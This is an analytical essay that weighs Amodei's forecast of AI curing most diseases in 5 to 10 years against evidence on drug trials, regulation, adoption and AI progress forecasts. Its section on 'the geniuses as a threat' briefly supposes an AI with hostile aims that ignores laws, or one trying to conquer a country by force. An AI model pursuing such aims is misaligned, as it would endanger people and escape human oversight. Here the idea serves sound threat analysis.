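By December 2026, the best-known AI-designed drug was rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company says it had a candidate ready within about 18 months, roughly half the usual time or less.

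The company first gave the drug to people in late 2021. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. But with only 17 or 18 patients in each group, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.95 or larger on the scale above. The drug's move to Phase III became public in July 2026 (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose, and called the trial the world's first Phase III for a drug developed with generative AI.

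Rentosertib took nearly five years to get from its first human dose to Phase III, compared with an average of about six. If the remaining stages take the average time, approval would come in 2031. AI saved perhaps two years before the trials began, but human testing will make up most of the drug's development.

Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib is further along. The biotechnology company Nimbus designed it with Schrödinger software that relies mainly on simulating physics, so it is debatable whether it counts as an AI drug. Zasocitinib beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a direct comparison in June 2026 (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA is due to decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

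Both drugs block the same protein, TYK2, so zasocitinib is evidence that computers can improve a molecule, but not that they can find a new way to treat a disease. Doctors can judge a psoriasis drug after 16 weeks, but more than three years will have passed between the start of zasocitinib's Phase III trials and the FDA's decision.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has not reached human trials five years after its founding. In January 2025 its head, Demis Hassabis, hoped to begin them by the end of that year. In November 2026 the company raised $5 billion and reported good results from laboratory and animal work, but its first drugs were still on the way to clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

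Other AI drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did no better than a placebo in 2023, and Recursion dropped its lead drug for a brain blood vessel disorder in 2025 after early signs of benefit faded. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, and 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase II. If those rates held and later stages went as usual, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs entering trials would win approval, compared with 8% of all drugs. But with only ten Phase II results, the true success rate in that phase could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, a range that includes the usual 29%.

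None of these drugs came from anything like the powerful AI the essay describes, so their success rates are a poor guide to what it could achieve. Their timetables are more useful, since even a much better molecule would go through the same trials and regulatory review. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, says the company already uses AI "for everything", from drafting documents to summarising safety reports, and aims to double the number of drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. He describes the gains as gradual, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a December article in MIT Technology Review.

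The same article calls it impossible for AI to cure humanity's ills in under a decade, because drugs typically spend seven years in human testing. That typical figure does not rule out faster cures for some diseases, since imatinib took less than half as long. It is a much more persuasive reason to doubt that all diseases could be cured in under a decade, including those where a treatment's benefit takes years to appear.

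### Regulatory changes in 2025 and 2026

Several governments have begun to speed up the system. In June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers for selected drugs, promising to review them in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. In February 2026, its leaders said they would normally ask for one main trial instead of two. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one will probably save more money than time.

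China halved its target time for approving trials of some innovative drugs to 30 working days in September 2025. Britain brought in new trial rules in April 2026, and its government had set a target of cutting trial set-up time from more than 250 days to 150.

A country that combined the fastest American review with Britain's planned saving would cut about 13 months from the average of 10.5 years, making the process only 1.1 times as fast. Phases II and III, the longest stages, would take as long as before.

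The change closest to Amodei's vision concerns rare genetic diseases. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a usually deadly liver disorder. They used a gene editor that researchers had built for his mutation in about six months. That November, FDA leaders proposed a way to approve such treatments on the evidence of a few patients, if the biology is clear and the patients improve. This could work well for single-gene diseases, where doctors know the cause and what happens without treatment, but it offers much less to people with depression or Alzheimer's, because nobody knows which fault to correct.

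### Whether institutions are the tighter limit

Tyler Cowen's objection on Marginal Revolution is a single sentence about human, legal and institutional limits, with no figures. The best evidence for his view is the bone density case, where the delay came largely from how companies and regulators worked. The COVID vaccines are the best evidence against it, since the same companies and regulators moved several times faster once they had a strong enough reason.

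Patel suggested to Amodei in their 2026 interview that restrictive laws could block many of AI's benefits. Amodei was less worried about rich countries, because he thinks regulators have a hard time stopping something that works and makes a lot of money. He gave an example he regrets, the sale of advanced chips to China. He had argued for a ban and believed that most of Congress agreed with him, but the sales went ahead because so much money was at stake. The reader who defended him at Asimov Press similarly argued that if regulators held back a miracle drug, someone would probably produce it illegally.

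This argument is stronger for medicines that already exist than for those that still need expensive trials, because nobody demands a drug that no company has tested. In osteoporosis, commercial pressure has worked against patients, and only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development despite a good animal model and millions of potential customers.

Money may already limit drug development more than ideas do. Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls offering a promising drug from a university to a large company, which replied that it had more good drugs than it could afford to pursue. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* retells the story and largely agrees with him that discovery is no longer the bottleneck.

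Based on BIO's success rates, if every drug that entered Phase I succeeded, the same number of entrants would produce almost 13 times as many approved drugs, which is more than the tenfold increase Amodei predicts. But only about 15% of drugs that enter Phase I now reach Phase III, so companies would have to run almost seven times as many expensive Phase III trials. If they could afford no more of these trials than they run today, approvals would only roughly double, even if every drug succeeded.

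Large effects could remove much of this limit. Raising the effect size from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the number of patients a trial needs by a factor of 16, so seven times as many trials could use fewer patients in total than today's. Regulators would have to accept less safety data before approval and collect more afterwards. Amodei asked for something close to this when he told Patel that rules written for drugs that barely work may be unnecessary for drugs with obvious benefits. His prediction therefore depends on both better drugs and a political choice that Cowen doubts will be made.

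### Adoption

The recent weight-loss drugs support Amodei's view that people generally use a new medicine once it exists. American regulators approved semaglutide for obesity in 2021. In a KFF poll in late 2025, about one in eight American adults said they were taking a drug of this kind, despite high prices and shortages.

Since about 2014, doctors have been able to cure more than 95% of hepatitis C cases with a few months of pills. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that by the end of 2022 only about a fifth of infected people worldwide had received treatment, and just over a third knew they had the virus. In the United States, only about a third of people with a diagnosis had been cured. Hepatitis C often causes no symptoms for years, so many people never get tested, and the drugs were very expensive at first. The cure reached only a minority of patients in roughly the time Amodei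 allows for his whole programme.

New medicines have taken even longer to reach people in poor countries. Effective combinations of HIV drugs appeared in 1996, but it took until about 2016 for half of the people with the virus to receive treatment. That followed a steep fall in prices and one of the largest aid programmes in history, the kind of effort Amodei says would be needed. A year after the first COVID vaccines, more than half of the world's population had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries.

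Amodei told Patel that he worries more about this gap than about regulation, because poor countries often lack working markets for medicine. Anthropic works with philanthropists on the problem because he does not expect it to go away on its own. He also worries about people in places like rural Mississippi.

Much of the interview's discussion of adoption was about software. Patel called slow diffusion an excuse for AI that isn't yet good enough. He argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's files in minutes. Amodei replied that large companies adopt even Anthropic's coding tool months later than small ones, because they have to satisfy lawyers and security staff and then train thousands of people. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast", and said that large revenues from AI might come one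 or two years after the country of geniuses, or conceivably five.

A medicine takes more steps to reach its users than a program does. Someone has to manufacture and distribute it, doctors have to learn about it, and an insurer or government has to pay for it. MIT Technology Review's article points out that drug companies employ sales forces of several thousand people, and that the technology industry has never created a successful drug company. Patients also have to keep taking the drug. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that only about half of people with long-term illnesses in rich countries take their medicines as prescribed. Amodei suggests in his chapter on mental health that AI could help people keep to their treatment, which would be useful for other diseases too.

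Amodei's predictions depend heavily on adoption, as cancer prevention shows. The first vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes almost all cervical cancer, was approved in 2006. By 2024, only about 31% of girls worldwide had received at least one dose. The 95% fall in new cancer cases that Amodei thinks possible would require many such medicines and much higher uptake.

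## Forecasts, surveys and later restatements of the claim

Between 2024 and 2026, Amodei dropped most of the conditions from his prediction about medicine. In the original essay, the 5 to 10 years began when powerful AI arrived. By November 2026 he was telling investors that cancer and several other kinds of disease would be gone in less than a decade, in a sentence that gave no starting point. Powerful AI as he defines it did not yet exist, and forecasts for similar milestones ranged from 2027 to about 2050.

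### The geniuses as a threat

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei uses the country of geniuses to describe a danger. He asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. These people might be completely obedient, or "strange and alien in their motivations". He admits the analogy is imperfect.

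This country may be much bigger than the one in the 2024 essay. The new figure of 50 million could combine the old number of copies with their speed, since five million copies working at ten times human speed would do the work of 50 million people. But Amodei adds speed separately, and now says that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people. Fifty million geniuses at 200 times human speed would do as much thinking as ten billion at normal speed. The difference might matter a great deal in a cyberattack, but would hardly matter in medicine, where experiments would already be the bottleneck.

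Amodei does not say in this passage whether the five limits from 2024 would hold the country back. In the same essay he repeats his definition of powerful AI, which still allows that the physical world may slow it down. That applies to attackers as well as doctors, but several of the limits are weaker for someone who wants to do harm.

The biggest difference is in the limits that people set. In the 2024 essay, AI waits for clinical trials because it obeys the law. A terrorist using AI, or an AI with hostile aims of its own, would have no reason to wait. Attackers also need much less evidence than a drug company, which has to show that a medicine is safe for thousands of people. An attacker can fail many times as long as one attempt succeeds. In searching for software weaknesses, as in OpenAI's attempt at 4,000 mathematics problems, a high failure rate is acceptable because successes are easy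 to recognise.

A biological attack would be slower, since someone would still have to obtain materials and grow the germ. But once released, the germ would spread by itself, while the defenders would have to test, make and distribute a treatment. Testing and manufacturing took most of a year even for the COVID vaccines, so slow trials would hold back the defence more than the attack.

Other threats face obstacles similar to those in medicine. An AI trying to conquer a country by force would need weapons, fuel and factories, which take years to build. So Amodei can consistently believe that cures will take 5 to 10 years and that some dangers will arrive much sooner, but he needs a separate argument for each danger, beyond the number of geniuses.

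He does expect economic effects to lag behind AI's capabilities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs over one to five years, although AI more capable than everyone might exist in only one or two. Gizmodo quotes him calling continued exponential progress "not certain", but saying that if it continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

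### "Relics of the past"

In September 2026, Amodei repeated that most major diseases could be cured in 5 to 10 years. "Could" keeps some of the essay's caution, but a claim about cures is more specific than one about 50 to 100 years of progress, since a field can advance a long way without curing its main diseases.

The strongest version of the claim came on 10 November, in a video for prospective Anthropic shareholders. Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) also quotes his hope for "an age of miracles", which he made conditional on "if we do this right". The headline presents his forecast as a promise and omits both "I think" and "if we do this right".

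In 2024 Amodei expressed a different level of confidence for each disease, and was noticeably less hopeful about people who already had Alzheimer's. In the video, the predicted outcome and deadline are the same for all four diseases.

The deadline is also tighter than it sounds. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 means before November 2036. In June, Amodei had said that powerful AI was likely if steady gains lasted another year or two, which suggests it would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The original window would then close between mid-2032 and mid-2038, so the new deadline rules out the slowest part of it. If powerful AI arrived in mid-2028, designed a perfect drug on its first day and needed seven years of human testing, doctors could start prescribing it in mid-2035, leaving about 16 months for the drug to reach everyone.

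"Relics of the past" could mean something weaker than elimination. Most people in rich countries would call polio a relic, although the virus still circulates elsewhere. On that reading, the prediction requires only that rich countries have effective treatments and use them widely. For cancer and heart disease, this would still require most older people to receive new treatments within a few years of approval.

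According to TechSpot, some medical experts accept that AI could help a great deal against cancer and Alzheimer's, but see no chance of a complete cure in ten years because trials take so long. Their objection is stronger for slow diseases such as Alzheimer's than for cancers where doctors can see results within weeks.

### What Amodei had to gain

Amodei had much more to gain from the prediction in November 2026 than in 2024. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days after the video came out. *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) puts the offering at $81 billion. The biotechnology executive Rami Elghandour said the medical claims reeked "of desperation". By then, Anthropic had bought several biotechnology start-ups and begun its own search for drugs, according to *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"* (박, 2026). Experts told CBS News that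 this work could be lucrative.

The prediction also appeals to the public. According to The Decoder, when Anthropic asked Americans for their three biggest hopes for AI, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, the most common choice. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes the passage of the video where Amodei goes straight from diseases to trust, saying that the company that gets the risks right will have "the license to operate".

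In August, Dario Amodei complained about the slogan that AI will cure cancer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that he also called the failure to deliver the fairest criticism of the industry that month. Three months later, he made a claim very similar to the slogan.

A financial interest does not make a forecast wrong, and Amodei had made a longer and more careful version of this one two years before the share sale. He may also have personal reasons for it, since on the day the shares began trading he spoke about a treatment that came too late for his father. The sale explains the missing conditions better than it explains the prediction. He also had a legal reason to keep "I think", because the protection that American law gives to companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

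OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made bolder claims a week earlier. TechSpot reports that he predicted significant advances in health within 12 to 18 months and said that AI might eventually make death a choice.

### Whether the 5 to 10 years have begun

By Amodei's six-part definition, the period had not begun by December 2026, although AI had some of the properties already.

| Property | Status in December 2026 |
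|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Close in mathematics, but not in choosing or planning research |
| Uses a remote worker's tools better than the best people | Uses most of the tools, but not always as well |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Often for hours and sometimes for days, but not reliably for weeks |
| Controls laboratory equipment | Some specialised systems do, but Claude does not yet |
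| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Fast enough at many tasks, but companies do not publish the number of copies |
| Copies work separately or together | Yes, though they tend to share the same mistakes |

The third property is the easiest to measure. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's "time horizon" is the human working time for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, Amodei cited a horizon of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

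Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a 40-hour week in about two months and a 160-hour month in about nine. But a model with a horizon of one week would still fail half of its week-long tasks. A project that needed five such tasks in a row would succeed about 3% of the time, if each task succeeded or failed independently and no one caught the mistakes.

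The first property is further away, because much of science depends on judgement that no computer can check. A Nobel-level biologist needs this judgement to decide which of a hundred possible experiments is worth a year of work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

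AI may be speeding up its own development, however. Earlier in November, METR had published a study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study's main findings. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by more than half and that other causes, such as more computing power, account for the rest.

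Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Another study of the same company, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found a bottleneck in how people use AI. By August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The two findings are compatible if employees can safely stop reading most of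 the output. If they cannot, human attention will limit how much faster the company can go.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts the same month. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow it down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so their forecast and METR's study are not independent reasons to expect powerful AI soon.

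If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, Amodei's window would end between the end of 2032 and the end of 2037. But a forecast about replacing AI researchers does not establish when the window opens for medicine, because an AI that could replace them might be brilliant at designing training programs and still have poor judgement about experiments on cells.

### What staff, the public and forecasters expect

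Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making such a discovery, as well as a skilled professional. They told respondents to ignore whether companies would actually use AI for the task.

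*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026) describes how Anthropic collected the answers. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online between 11 and 23 August 2026 and weighted the results to match the population. Half answered about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff about 2030 that month and did not weight the results.

The public's 39% excludes people who said they did not know, who made up 12 to 21% of respondents depending on the question. Including them would lower it to between 31 and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure rose to 44%.

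Staff see AI improving every day, often before anyone else does, but they also work for a company whose value depends on that improvement. Their experience may explain part of the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task by at least three quarters. However, most of the staff do not run biology laboratories, so they learn little from their experience about how long it takes to test a drug.

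Neither group answered the question that Amodei's prediction raises. AI could make one Nobel-level discovery without having the judgement or range of his geniuses, and the discovery would not itself be a cure. Immunologists won Nobel Prizes decades before most of the treatments based on their work were developed. A respondent could also reasonably answer yes because of the mathematics AI has already done.

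The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, between 20 April and 11 May. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

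- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. The superforecasters said 2047. Experts also gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 if it happened at all, or roughly 20% overall.

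These dates are for the panel's AGI, which is defined differently from Amodei's powerful AI. The panel's standard is a professional at the 90th percentile, who is much less capable than the Nobel Prize winner in Amodei's definition. But the panel's AGI has to meet that standard in every occupation, from tax law to film editing, while Amodei requires only most relevant fields. The panel's AGI also has to be affordable and to convince most of the panel, so a system could lead biology research for years before it qualified. If powerful AI did take until 2050, though, Amodei's window would end between 2055 and 2060.

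The panel also has a short record on AI, and its near-term forecasts were too slow. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. Experts did not expect eight-hour tasks at that success rate until 2030. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as METR now finds for its main measure, models would reach eight hours about five months after the Mythos result.

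A bad forecast of software tasks doesn't prove that the 2050 date is wrong. The panel may expect AI to master most tasks quickly but take decades on the last few, like the weak links in economists' models. But its experts have already revised some views. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%.

### Normal technology

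The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around the new machines, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in medicine and other areas where mistakes can kill.

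Amodei agrees with much of this, since his own list of limits includes laws, habits and slow experiments. He disagrees about how quickly people can get around them. Factories took 40 years to absorb electricity. If medicine took as long to absorb AI, and made a century of progress in that time, the speedup would be 2.5 times. Amodei predicts a speedup of at least five times.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people at most real-world thinking, because people already work in teams and use tools. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are strong evidence against this in at least one field. They don't weaken the argument about adoption, because nobody needs to rebuild a hospital or run a trial to use a theorem. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he was not surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.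 He had also worked on the study in which reviewers rejected both of the AI agents' papers.

Other critics think Amodei exaggerates the limits. Mowshowitz reads METR's study as a sign that AI could be fully in charge of improving itself in less than a year, with no clear obstacle. If that happened, progress would be unlikely to pause at a country of 50 million geniuses, because the geniuses would design better successors and more efficient ways to run them. Amodei replies that the returns to intelligence diminish.

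METR's results bear on only half of that reply. They suggest that extra intelligence still brings large returns in AI research, but they don't show whether it does in biology. Mowshowitz could be right about AI research while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals, in which case very capable AI would arrive soon but cures would still come late.

Records of scientists' work could help settle this better than more opinion polls. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists analysed 207,000 research sessions to learn which scientific tasks people use AI for and how it might speed up discovery. Such data can show where scientists find AI useful. To test Amodei's prediction, researchers would also need to follow the same projects into the laboratory and the clinic and measure whether they finished sooner.
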